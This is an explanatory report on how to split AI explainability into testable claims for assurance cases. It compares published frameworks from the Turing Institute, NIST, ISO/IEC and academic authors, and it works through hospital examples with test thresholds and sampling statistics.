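# Breaking Explainability into Testable Claims for AI Assurance

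## What explainability and assurance cases are

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Doctors, lenders and regulators ask for it because they are accountable for decisions that a machine helped to make. Assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence that a system has some quality. It usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has that quality in a stated setting. Engineers have written assurance cases about safety for decades. Writing one about explainability is harder because people who agree that a system should be explainable often disagree about what would show that it is.

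*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. For each network, it includes a chart with one bar per input, such as sedation level, ventilator mode or age. A longer bar means the input has more influence on the predictions. Suppose two reviewers look at one of these charts. One calls the system explainable because the longest bars belong to things a clinician would check anyway. The other objects that nobody has shown that the bars match what the network computes, or asked a ward doctor to use them. Both have a point, but they can't settle the disagreement by studying the chart for longer, because nobody has said what would settle it.

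Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attribute the lack of agreement to the number of separate communities with a stake in the question, whose concerns are compatible but not identical. *Components of an Assurance Case*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists some of the questions that the bare statement "explainable to users" leaves open: whether the users are experts or lay people, where they can turn if an automated explanation does not satisfy them, and how the team checked that the information behind the explanation is valid.

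### Kinds of explanation

A model is intrinsically interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The standard example is a short decision tree, where the reader answers a question at each fork until reaching an output, and the path taken is the explanation. Linear regression usually counts too. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) caution in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that even these models become hard to follow when they have more inputs than a person can grasp, or inputs of very mixed kinds, as is common in medicine. A specification that calls for a decision tree therefore guarantees little about interpretability unless it also states the tree's size.

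Neural networks and large collections of trees are too complex to read in this way, so people rely on post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Most of the difficulty arises because these accounts can misdescribe the model. A decision tree avoids this problem because the path that explains its output is part of the tree itself.

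Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the prediction for one patient, and a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. Someone contesting a decision needs a local explanation after the event, as McDermid and colleagues point out, while a regulator considering approval needs a global one before deployment. A global explanation can be built from local ones. Jia and colleagues made their global chart by averaging local scores over the whole dataset, but averaging can hide an input's influence. If the scores keep their signs, an input that pushes half the predictions up and the other half down by the same amount gets an average score of zero.

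The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes a different distinction in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*. Outcome-based explanations give the reasons for a particular decision in plain language, while process-based explanations show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system. A borrower who asks why she was refused a loan wants an outcome-based explanation, but if she asks who checked the training data for bias, she wants a process-based one, which a chart of input scores cannot provide.

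Those charts come from feature attribution, the most popular kind of post hoc explanation, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Suppose a model's output is 2a + 5b, and in the case being explained a = 4 and b = 1. Compared with a reference case where both are zero, a scores 8 and b scores 5, which add up to the output, 13. If a is already 4 in the reference case, it scores 0, even though the model has not changed. Neural networks have no formula this simple, so attribution methods either alter the inputs and measure how the output changes, or use the network's gradients (how steeply the output changes with each input). Methods based on Shapley values, from game theory, treat the inputs as players in a team and the prediction as winnings to share out. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so in practice software approximates it.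 DeepLIFT, the method behind the ventilator charts, compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input that the user picks. Jia and colleagues picked the lowest value of every input in the data.

Scores like these can reveal differences between models that are almost equally accurate. The two ventilator networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate. Ethnicity, gender and age all scored near zero for the less accurate network, while age and gender scored higher for the other. This difference gives a regulator good reason to ask more questions, but McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the network with the near-zero scores is less biased, since making a model formally blind to such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it.

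A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree or a list of rules, fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex model so that people can read it in place of the original. It can imitate the whole model or just its behaviour around one input. LIME, a widely used method, does the latter by varying the input slightly many times, recording the complex model's outputs and fitting a simple model to the results. The ICO's *Annexe 3* notes that surrogates often fail to capture the full extent of curved relationships and of interactions among many inputs. Capturing these is usually the reason for using a complex model.

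### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Some writers call it fidelity or explanation accuracy. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

An invented example shows how the two differ. A bank's model refuses loans to applicants from certain postcodes and does not use income, but people in those postcodes mostly earn less. An analyst fits a surrogate that uses income but not postcode. The surrogate reproduces most of the model's decisions and yields the explanation that the bank refused a particular application because the applicant's income was too low. The loan officer finds this convincing, and perhaps the applicant does too, but it is false, because a pay rise would not change the decision, while a move to a nearby postcode might. The analyst could still truthfully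 report a high rate of agreement between the surrogate and the model, because income and postcode lead to the same decisions for ordinary applicants.

One item in the ICO's *Task 3*, a checklist for organisations that build explainable systems, is that accounts should be "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable". Each of those qualities needs its own evidence. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense is an easy way to learn whether it is plausible, but the bank's false account would have passed that test.

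### The parts of an assurance case

The Turing Institute and the University of York run a free tool for building assurance cases, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* introduces it with a small case about explainability. At the top stands the claim "The outputs of the AI system are explainable by trained professionals". Three narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence:

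| Property claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "User training is sufficient to interpret the behaviour of the system" | Details of user training |
| "The model used is intrinsically interpretable" | Details of model architecture |
| "Accessible documentation is available to assist users with forming explanations" | Documentation |

The goal claim at the top is the statement that the whole case is meant to justify. It is too short and general for any document or test result to support directly. The property claims in the table make it specific through narrower statements about the system, the project or its users. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, these have to be propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. The evidence at the bottom consists of test results, survey findings and records of what the team did. Larger cases also have strategies,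 which group the property claims into strands such as "use interpretable models" or "offer user-friendly documentation". Strategies show how the team divided up the goal and are not themselves claims about the system. Setting them out makes a missing strand easier to notice.

Context specifies the setting in which the claims should hold. The Turing Institute's guide contrasts a system that healthcare professionals use to triage patients in a hospital with one that patients use themselves through a smartphone app. The goal claim could be identical for both, but the training claim in the table would make little sense for the app. Context can also be very detailed. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set the goal claim that a computer simulation of UK air traffic is realistic and accurate enough for its intended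 uses, and they attach a separate context entry to each of six terms in it. The airspace entry, for example, specifies altitudes from 19,500 to 66,000 feet and excludes military aircraft except where they affect civil traffic. They do not yet claim that the simulation meets the goal. For now, the case sets out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet.

An assumption is a claim that the argument relies on but does not support, for example that a technique is a sound way to evaluate a model. Writing it down lets an outsider challenge it. Keane and colleagues also record justifications, such as why the team chose one measure over another.

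A step of reasoning connects a piece of evidence to a claim. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) call this step a warrant, a term they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For example, you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is very likely at the door. The knock supports that conclusion only because you expected your friend at that hour.

The Turing Institute describes its own example as "simple (but incomplete)", and much of what is missing is the warrants. Details of a training course show that the course exists but not that it is *sufficient*, and a manual shows only that someone wrote one. Details of the architecture come closest to supporting their claim, but they do not establish whether these professionals can follow this model. All three claims would need rewording before a test could refute them. The goal claim also refers to explainability *by* professionals,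 whereas the Institute's longer guide refers to explainability *to* users. A nurse who understands an output may still be unable to explain it to a patient, so a team would have to decide which meaning it intends.

Assurance cases come from safety engineering. UK defence, nuclear power and rail require them, as do the NHS's safety standards for health IT, according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020). Burr and Leslie extended the method to ethical goals such as fairness and explainability, and called the result ethical assurance. They argued that safety and reliability are too narrow as aims, since a power station can be safe and reliable in certain respects and still pollute its surroundings.

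### Explainability as a goal and explanations as evidence

A team can use an assurance case to justify the claim that a system is explainable, as in the Turing Institute's example. It can also use an explanation as one piece of evidence for another claim, usually that the system is safe. People often confuse these two roles, which require different evidence.

Jia and colleagues used explanations as evidence in their ventilator assurance case. The top claim is that the model meets a safety requirement to predict in time when a patient is ready to come off the machine. A feature attribution chart supports a lower-level claim that the model has learned medically valid associations. The five highest-scoring inputs were sedation level, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, which fits the medical literature and the opinion of the clinicians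 they consulted. Alongside the claim about associations, they make a separate claim that their choice of attribution method is reasonable.

Clinicians' agreement with a chart shows that the chart is plausible, but it is evidence about the network only if the chart is also faithful. To support faithfulness, Jia and colleagues offer two general advantages of DeepLIFT: it copes with abrupt changes in the gradient, and it does not give an input a score of zero merely because the input's effect has levelled off. These are sensible reasons for picking the method, but they do not test whether its charts are faithful to this network. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also identified this gap. It held that explanations could give a certifying authority confidence, but that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct were still lacking. Jia and colleagues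 conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but insufficient on their own, and that clinical trials will often be necessary as well. More recently, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposed entering explanations as evidence in the hazard logs and clinical safety cases of NHS systems, which makes their correctness matter more.

Success in one role does not guarantee success in the other. A developer may use an attribution chart to find a fault in the training data. This strengthens the safety argument even if no clinician sees the chart, but it does not show that clinicians can understand the outputs. A decision tree with six questions may be clear to every nurse on the ward and still be dangerous because the questions are the wrong ones.

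Some cases fall in between. Burr and Leslie discuss an argument pattern that the safety researchers Ward and Habli published in 2020. An argument pattern is a reusable template of the claims that a certain kind of goal usually needs. The main claim in this one is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable, in some specified sense, in the intended context, with the specifics left for a team to fill in. That looks like explainability as a goal, but the pattern treats interpretability as a way to make the system safe to operate. Burr and Leslie object that this leaves out other reasons for interpretability, such as a patient's informed consent. The reason matters because a team concerned only with safety can stop once it has shown that clinicians understand enough to catch dangerous errors, whereas consent requires patients to understand something as well.

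## How experts and standards bodies have divided explainability

A team that wants to claim explainability can draw its property claims from published lists. Since 2020, safety researchers, a US measurement institute, the Turing Institute and an international standards committee have all published lists of what such a claim could contain. They drew on their own judgement, earlier literature and, in some cases, workshops or public comments. Teams have good reason to consider the listed items, because informed people thought they mattered, but these groups did not run experiments to find out which way of dividing the goal leads to better explanations.

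### Right method, right context, right format

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) divides the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable into three claims, which are that the project uses the right method, in the right context and in the right format. Ward and Habli built on a 2012 paper by Fischer about context-aware systems, which are software that adapts to its user's circumstances.

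The method must provide the type of interpretability the goal requires and be faithful enough for the purpose. Investigating accidents, for example, requires a method that can explain single decisions. Context covers time, setting and audience. A diagnostic tool may need to give doctors a reason with every prediction, while a self-driving car may need to give one only after an incident. An explanation available only in the engineers' office does not help a doctor in the clinic. Format concerns whether the audience can follow the presentation.

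Ward and Habli tried the pattern on DeepMind's published system for diagnosing retinal disease. The first of its two neural networks turns an eye scan into a map of the eye's tissues, and the second uses that map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Nobody has interpreted either network, but retinal clinicians can read the map, and they also normally work from tissues to diagnosis. Ward and Habli therefore claim transparency only for the logic of the whole system. The context claims follow easily because retinal clinicians see the map in the clinic, alongside each diagnosis.

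They call this method faithful by definition, because the explanation of the system's logic is that logic. This is true of the order of the steps. A clinician who compares the map with the scan can catch a mislabelled tissue before she relies on the diagnosis, which is an advantage over a single network with no readable intermediate stage. However, she cannot see from the map which parts of it led to the diagnosis. If the diagnosing network had learned to rely on a quirk in how the map draws boundaries, the map would look the same. The example therefore supports claims about what information reaches the diagnosing network much better than claims about why that network chose a particular disease.

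The evidence in the worked retinal example consists of the map and the structure of the system. Ward and Habli assert some of the other premises without evidence, such as that clinicians need an explanation with every diagnosis. They say a team should evaluate whether stakeholders find the explanations satisfying and whether the explanations are faithful and relevant, but they don't test any of these qualities with clinicians in the example. They also left it to future work to improve the pattern with feedback from machine learning practitioners.

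### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specialises in measurement, and its staff wanted a division that could eventually lead to metrics. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, settled on four principles after a public workshop and a period of public comment:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
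- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. Phillips and colleagues kept it deliberately broad to fit many kinds of system, and they left correctness and intelligibility to the next two principles. It works as an entry condition because an explanation must exist before anyone can judge it. A lender that attaches "your application did not meet our criteria" to every refusal arguably satisfies it. The property claim "the system provides explanations" is equally weak unless other claims accompany it.

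Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it and why they asked. That also changes as people gain experience with a system, so a result from users in their first week may not hold a year later. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, their term for faithfulness, from decision accuracy, because a system's account of how it reached an answer can be true or false whether or not the answer is right.

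These two principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may reflect the system's process closely but be useless to most readers, while a short one may be clear but leave out most of the process. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It suits a wide audience that has to act quickly, but some metrics would rate its accuracy as low because it does not say why the forecasters issued the warning. The alert is incomplete, but nothing in it is false. A team that reports a single accuracy score will not know whether a low score reflects omissions or falsehoods. These faults need different remedies, because an omission may be harmless if the reader can ask for more detail, but more detail does not help someone who has already acted on a false reason.

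The knowledge limits principle concerns the system more than its explanations. A bird classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird instead of naming the most likely species. It should also report when a photograph shows a bird but is too blurry to identify. A clear account of why the system called an apple a robin would satisfy the other three principles, which is a good argument for having this one. But Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate it, and they left it out of their review of evaluation methods.

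They also judged people's explanations of their own decisions against the principles, and people did badly. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. Research on forensic scientists found that most of the ways they explain evidence to juries are misleading or confusing. Phillips and colleagues suggest that human performance could serve as a benchmark for AI systems. These findings also matter for goal claims that rely on professionals to explain decisions, such as the Turing Institute's example in the previous section, because a doctor's account of why she accepted a recommendation is not necessarily more faithful than a computed one.

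### Patterns built through workshops

Burr and Powell's 2022 pattern grew out of workshops with people who regulate, build, study and use digital mental healthcare technologies, which include therapy apps, chatbots and tools that advise psychiatrists. The pattern appears in *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, a chapter of an Alan Turing Institute report. Another chapter, *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance*, describes the workshops. Policy-makers, regulators, developers and researchers attended two of them. People who had used such technologies attended separate workshops, one online and one in person, which the mental health research charity McPin Foundation helped to run. These users looked at claims from a fictional development team, discussed whether they found them reassuring and proposed the evidence they would want to see.

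The users raised concerns that a purely technical review would probably have missed. One asked, "Who holds the purse strings?", and the pattern now recommends a statement about funding and conflicts of interest. Users also linked explanation to consent, with one saying of the usual privacy policies that "it is not consent because you are not informed".

The workshops are weaker evidence for the pattern's overall structure. The professionals split into two groups to build assurance cases, one on fair outcomes for patients and the other on supporting psychiatrists' professional judgement. Neither group finished, and neither chose explainability as its goal. Burr and Powell chose explainability for one of their patterns because it could bring together concerns that participants had raised under other names, including transparency and informed consent. In the feedback survey, 13 of 15 respondents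 agreed that the assurance method would help identify ethical risks. This is encouraging for assurance cases in general, but the sample was very small and the question was not about the explainability pattern.

The pattern's goal claim has two branches, which use the ICO's distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations. Below them are four arguments:

- **Transparency and accountability** covers who was responsible for the project, why the team included or excluded certain data, and who paid for the work.
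- **Responsible project governance** has three parts. They concern whether stakeholders took a meaningful part in decisions, whether the model is interpretable enough, and whether the team can communicate with its audience, including about probabilities and under time pressure.
- **Informed and autonomous decision-making** covers whether explanations are expressive enough without overwhelming people, and whether users can challenge an outcome as well as hear the reasons for it.
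- **Sustainable impact** covers whether explanations keep their value over time. Burr and Powell compare a person who gives the same excuse for being late every day. A chatbot that keeps repeating an irrelevant explanation loses its users' trust in a similar way.

Burr and Powell do not give faithfulness its own argument, although they note that accountability depends on accurate explanations. A team could cover governance, consent and communication thoroughly and still describe the model wrongly, so it would be wise to add an explicit claim about faithfulness.

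Burr and Powell deliberately prescribe no evidence, for two reasons. The right evidence depends on the setting, the technique and the audience, none of which a general pattern specifies. They also want developers and regulators to be free to choose evidence as standards develop, since many of the relevant standards did not exist in 2022. Both reasons are sensible, but the decision makes it harder to compare assurance cases from different manufacturers. One developer at the workshops had made this complaint about such an open-ended method, and argument patterns were part of the organisers' answer. A shared pattern makes the claims comparable, but one manufacturer can still support a claim about communication with a user trial while another uses a leaflet.

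A more detailed pattern followed in 2024, as working material for a workshop on digital twins in health, which are computer models of a patient. In the TEA-DT project's *Explainability Argument Pattern*, the goal claim is "The outputs of the digital twin are explainable to patients." The context adds that a trained healthcare professional will give the explanation. The goal therefore covers explainability both *by* professionals and *to* patients, which the Turing Institute's introductory example left unclear. The pattern groups 22 main property claims under five strategies:

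| Strategy | Sample property claim |
|---|---|
| Communication method | "The user interface supports timely delivery of explanations." |
| Patient understanding | "The features used by the system are meaningful and intelligible to patients." |
| User training | "The model is sufficiently interpretable by relevant users." |
| Adequate scope of explanations | The automated explanations are accurate |
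| Transparency | "Mechanisms exist to support contestability of decisions by patients." |

The draft handles faithfulness better than its predecessor. It includes a narrower claim under the claim that automated explanations are accurate, which is that the methods represent the underlying architecture well enough. It is also more specific about patient understanding, with separate claims for age groups, cultural backgrounds and levels of education, so that a good average cannot hide poor understanding in one group.

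Other parts of the draft need work. "The outputs are explainable to patients through written reports" repeats the goal claim and adds a medium. The draft also lists an intrinsically interpretable model and post hoc techniques side by side, although these are options to choose between. A team with a small logistic regression has little need for post hoc techniques, and if it copied the whole list it would end up with claims it had no reason to make. The TEA-DT project seems to have expected such problems. It instructs reviewers to assume that many relevant claims are missing and invites them to flag any claim they would not know how to support.

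### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, were more interested in the explanations than in the organisations that provide them. They collected the qualities that earlier authors had asked for, merged different names for the same idea and tried to reduce the overlap. This left twelve properties, which they treat as matters of degree:

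| Concerns | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model |
| | Completeness | It covers enough of what the model does |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| | Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people can understand |
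| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
| | Confidence | It includes accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | It agrees with what people already know or believe |
| | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

Continuity is close to what this report calls stability, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Separating correctness from completeness also removes the ambiguity in NIST's tornado example, where the alert scores well on correctness and badly on completeness. Making the alert more complete would make it less compact, so no explanation can be expected to reach the maximum on all twelve properties. For an assurance case, somebody has to decide how much of each property is enough for the audience, and the list includes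 no guidance on how to do that.

Nauta and colleagues then used the properties to examine how researchers evaluate their own methods. They searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new way to explain a model. A third of these relied only on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look reasonable but are easy to cherry-pick. Some authors who reported no measurements argued that they didn't need any because their model was interpretable by design. Of the 312 papers, 58% included measured tests of some kind and 22% included studies with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies, in about 16 papers, used experts in the field where the method would be applied.

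The measured tests were also narrow. Of the papers with any measurements, 73, or about two in five, reported tests of just one of the twelve properties. Often that property was coherence, which is usually tested by comparing an explanation with what experts would expect. If a model has learned something absurd, a faithful explanation of it will look absurd and score badly, while a false but sensible one will score well. The ventilator chart in the previous section had the same weakness. A paper can therefore report a good quantitative result even if nobody has tested whether the explanation is faithful.

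These figures describe research papers that are now old. By the end of the survey, the share of papers with measured tests had risen slightly, while the share with human studies had stayed at around 20%. Researchers still use the list to choose their tests. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper about explaining models that classify time series, covers correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree. Nauta and colleagues list this as an accepted test, but it needs no human judgement, so anyone who cites a coherence score as evidence of plausibility should check how the researchers obtained it. The next section explains how a property such as continuity becomes a claim with a threshold.

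### The international specification

In September 2025, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability written by their joint subcommittee on AI. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where each one applies, not to set a level that explanations must reach.

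Most of the specification helps readers to match a need to a method. Its taxonomy has four parts:

- **Needs** include the expertise of the audience and the scope, completeness and depth of the information.
- **Forms** range from numbers and pictures to text, examples and interactive tools.
- **Technical approaches** include post hoc methods and intrinsically interpretable components.
- **Technical constraints** cover how general a method is, how much access to the model it requires and how it has to be displayed.

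Even one person can need different kinds of explanation. ISO/IEC describes a judge who has to decide whether to use a risk assessment tool in upcoming bail cases, which calls for a global explanation. Later, the same judge wants to know how reliable one score is in a particular case, which calls for a local explanation.

ISO/IEC defines an explanation as expressing either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, regardless of what actually affected the system. Under this wording, the bank's false account in the previous section could count as an explanation, since low income would be a sufficient ground for refusing a loan. ISO/IEC also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's real decisions.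 The bank's surrogate would also do well on this measure. A team that cites the specification to support a claim about faithfulness should state that its explanations are rationales.

ISO/IEC goes further and accepts that an explanation for an end user can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. It reasons that several paths often lead from input to output, and that the user benefits most from hearing about the inputs within their control. This is defensible when the explanation selects from factors that did influence the output, since a borrower can act on advice about her debts but not about her age. It is much harder to defend when the explanation names something that had no influence, because the borrower may spend a year changing the wrong thing. Ward and Habli are stricter about safety-critical systems, where they want explanations to be reliably faithful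 as well as convincing.

The specification has one clause on evaluating the explainability component, meaning the part of a system that supplies explanations, and another on how explainability contributes to evaluating the system. These clauses reflect the distinction between explainability as a goal and explanations as evidence. According to the ISO/IEC contents list, the specification has about two pages on evaluating the component and about 24 on describing methods. An annex covers concerns and limitations. In the ISO/IEC draft of March 2025, its headings included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and excessive persuasion. Excessive persuasion matters to anyone who measures success by user satisfaction, because an explanation can be so persuasive that people stop checking the output.

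### Where the breakdowns agree

The table compares the topics a team would consider under each breakdown. "Partly" means that the topic appears in some form but has no clear claim or property of its own.

| Breakdown | Faithfulness | Understanding | Timing | Contestability | Governance | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and Habli | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Responsibility for the project |
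| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | How people use the system once deployed |
| Alan Turing Institute, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Stability |
| TEA-DT project, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | When the system should decline to answer |
| Nauta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | The organisation around the model |
| ISO/IEC | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Transparency, which it treats as a separate topic |

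Understanding appears in every row, and every row covers faithfulness at least partly. This agreement is weak evidence that experts have converged on the core of explainability, or that a team can stop once it has covered the columns, because the experts did not work independently. Burr and Powell took elements from Ward and Habli's pattern and from the guidance that the Turing Institute had written with the ICO, and they cite NIST. Phillips and colleagues had reviewed the same guidance. Ward and Habli, Phillips and colleagues, and Nauta and colleagues all cite Lipton's essay on the different meanings of interpretability and Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 proposal for a science of it. The wording overlaps too, since Nauta and colleagues summarise correctness as "nothing but the truth", and NIST's report quotes another researcher, Weller, who compares faithfulness to the same courtroom oath.

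Faithfulness is still worth including. The case for it rests on examples like the bank's false explanation, and would be just as strong if only one list had mentioned it. But because the lists draw on some of the same papers, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are complete. If an influential early paper left something out, everything that draws on it can have the same gap.

There are also more direct signs that the lists are incomplete. Burr and Powell consulted people who had used mental health technology and came away with a claim about funding that appears in neither NIST's principles nor the twelve properties. The technology has also changed since Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no system could yet hold a two-way conversation with a user about its explanations. Chatbots now routinely answer follow-up questions, but neither list requires those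 answers to be consistent with the explanation the user was given first.

Systems in use would provide better evidence of whether a list is complete. A team could take a system whose explanations satisfy every item on a list, record the complaints, misunderstandings and incidents that still occur, and check whether any of them point to a missing claim. Ward and Habli's plan to collect practitioners' feedback would be an easier start, although practitioners are more likely to notice a confusing claim than a missing one. Until somebody does this work, the lists are most useful as prompts. A team that leaves out timing or contestability should be able to say why, and it still has to argue that the claims it keeps are sufficient for its own goal.

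## Writing a property claim that a test can refute

Several of the claims in these patterns are hard to refute. If a hospital claims that its user training is sufficient, almost any course supports the claim and no particular result counts against it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) set a stricter rule in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, which proposes a standard for recording the evidence behind AI answers. They count a property as established only under a stated test condition, success criterion and failure boundary, and they define each property together with the way it fails. Evidence recoverability, for example, means that a reviewer can later reconstruct which sources were behind an answer. It fails if a system update makes the recorded path impossible to restore.

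A team can treat explainability in the same way. In an invented example, a hospital's model reads every adult patient's record each morning and flags those at high risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours. It flags about 3 patients in every 100. A ward nurse sees each flag with some reasons beside it and decides whether to call a doctor. The hospital's goal claim is that the flags are explainable to ward nurses.

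### The parts of a testable claim

A claim needs an object, which can be the model, the explanation method or the people who use the explanations. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* divides the possibilities more finely and separately lists the learning algorithm, the model's overall logic, the logic of the whole system and single decisions. The object determines which tests are relevant. For example, a survey of nurses can't refute "The reasons on the screen are accurate", because that claim is about the explanation method. The claim "Nurses understand the reasons" is about nurses, and it can be true even if the reasons are false.

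The claim also has to name an audience and something that audience does. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), describes a workshop where delegates distinguished between clinicians and patients. In their view, clinicians need to check that a suggestion fits known medical practice, while patients mostly want a readable account of how someone reached a decision about their health. A claim that either group will "understand" an explanation is too vague. A nurse might use an explanation to predict the next flag, spot a mistaken one or tell a family why the doctor is coming, and she could do one of these tasks well and another badly.

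Test cases should reflect the operational distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs the system receives in use. Textbook emergencies would probably make the hospital's explanations look clearer than they are for routine cases. But because the model flags only 3% of patients, a nurse who has learned nothing from the explanations could predict "no flag" for every patient in a purely random sample and be right about 97% of the time. The team may therefore include extra flagged patients, as long as it reports doing so.

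That leaves the measure, the threshold and the observation that would refute the claim. The team should settle all three before it sees any results, and have a reason for the threshold, such as the number of misread flags the ward can cope with. If nobody can describe the refuting observation, the claim is not ready for testing.

### The Turing Institute's claims, rewritten

The evidence in the Turing Institute's introductory example shows that a training course, a model architecture and some documentation exist, but not that they are enough for anyone to explain an output.

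Here is how the invented hospital might rewrite the three property claims:

| | Training | Interpretable model | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Nurses who took the course | The model | The user guide |
| Audience and task | Ward nurses predict whether the model will flag a patient | Ward nurses trace a flag by hand | Ward nurses find out whether anyone has tested the model on pregnant patients |
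| Operational distribution | 20 new cases from the past year, half of them flagged | Every possible input, since the limit is on the structure | Day and night shifts, on ward computers |
| Measure | Correct predictions, a month after the course | Questions per path and number of endpoints | Time taken to reach the right answer |
| Threshold | At least 27 of 30 nurses get 16 or more right | One decision tree with at most 6 questions per path and 20 endpoints | At least 27 of 30 nurses finish within two minutes |
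| Refuting observation | Four or more nurses get fewer than 16 right | Any path has a seventh question, or any question uses another model's score | Four or more nurses run out of time or answer wrongly |

The test of the training claim is now a forward simulation, in which someone uses an explanation to predict the model's output on new inputs. A nurse who tossed a coin would get 16 or more right only about six times in a thousand, so a pass is unlikely to be luck. But the claim covers only the 30 nurses in the test. If only 80% of all the hospital's nurses could reach that score, a random group of 30 would still have about a 12% chance of producing 27 or more passes. To make the claim about every nurse, a team needs a larger sample or a higher threshold.

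Anyone with access to the model can check the structural claim completely, without sampling. Without the rule against using another model's score, a tree could begin with the question "Is the risk score above 0.7?" and satisfy every size limit while relying on a hidden neural network for most of the prediction. But the limits of 6 questions and 20 endpoints are guesses about what a nurse can follow. The forward simulation would reveal whether a tree that meets them still confuses people.

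The documentation task is the narrowest of the three. It shows that nurses can find a limit the guide contains, but it can't reveal a limit the developers never discovered.

### What 59 agreements out of 59 show

Suppose the hospital finds that the small tree is not accurate enough. It switches to a neural network and gives the nurses a surrogate tree that imitates the network. The structural claim is now false, so the team instead claims that the surrogate and the network disagree on fewer than 5% of patients. The team draws 59 patients at random, and the two models agree on all 59.

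If the true disagreement rate were exactly 5%, each patient would have a 0.95 chance of producing agreement, and the chance of 59 agreements in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 0.049. A higher disagreement rate would make that chance smaller. The team can therefore reject a disagreement rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Fifty-eight agreements in a row would not be enough, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051. To rule out a rate of 1% or more at the same confidence, the team would need 299 agreements out of 299.

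The 95% describes the test procedure, not this particular surrogate. A surrogate that disagrees with its model on 5% or more of patients passes the test less than 5% of the time. Passing does not mean that this surrogate has a 95% chance of disagreeing on fewer than 5% of patients, because that chance also depends on how plausible such low disagreement was before the test.

A single disagreement would fail the test but would not refute the claim, because even a surrogate with a true disagreement rate of 1% has about a 45% chance of at least one disagreement in 59 patients. Seven or more disagreements would be strong evidence that the rate is above 5%, since a surrogate with a true rate of 5% would produce that many less than 3% of the time. One to six disagreements would neither establish nor refute the claim, so the team should decide in advance what to do in that case. For instance, it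 could plan for 93 patients from the start, which allows one disagreement at the same level of confidence.

All of this holds only if the team drew the patients independently and at random from the operational distribution and did not use them to fit the surrogate. Fifty-nine morning records from the same five patients are closer to five cases than to 59. A summer sample may not represent winter, when more patients have chest infections. The model and the surrogate also have to stay the same after the test. The team gets only one attempt, because if it draws a new sample each time it fails, a surrogate with a 5% disagreement rate has about a 14% chance of passing within three tries.

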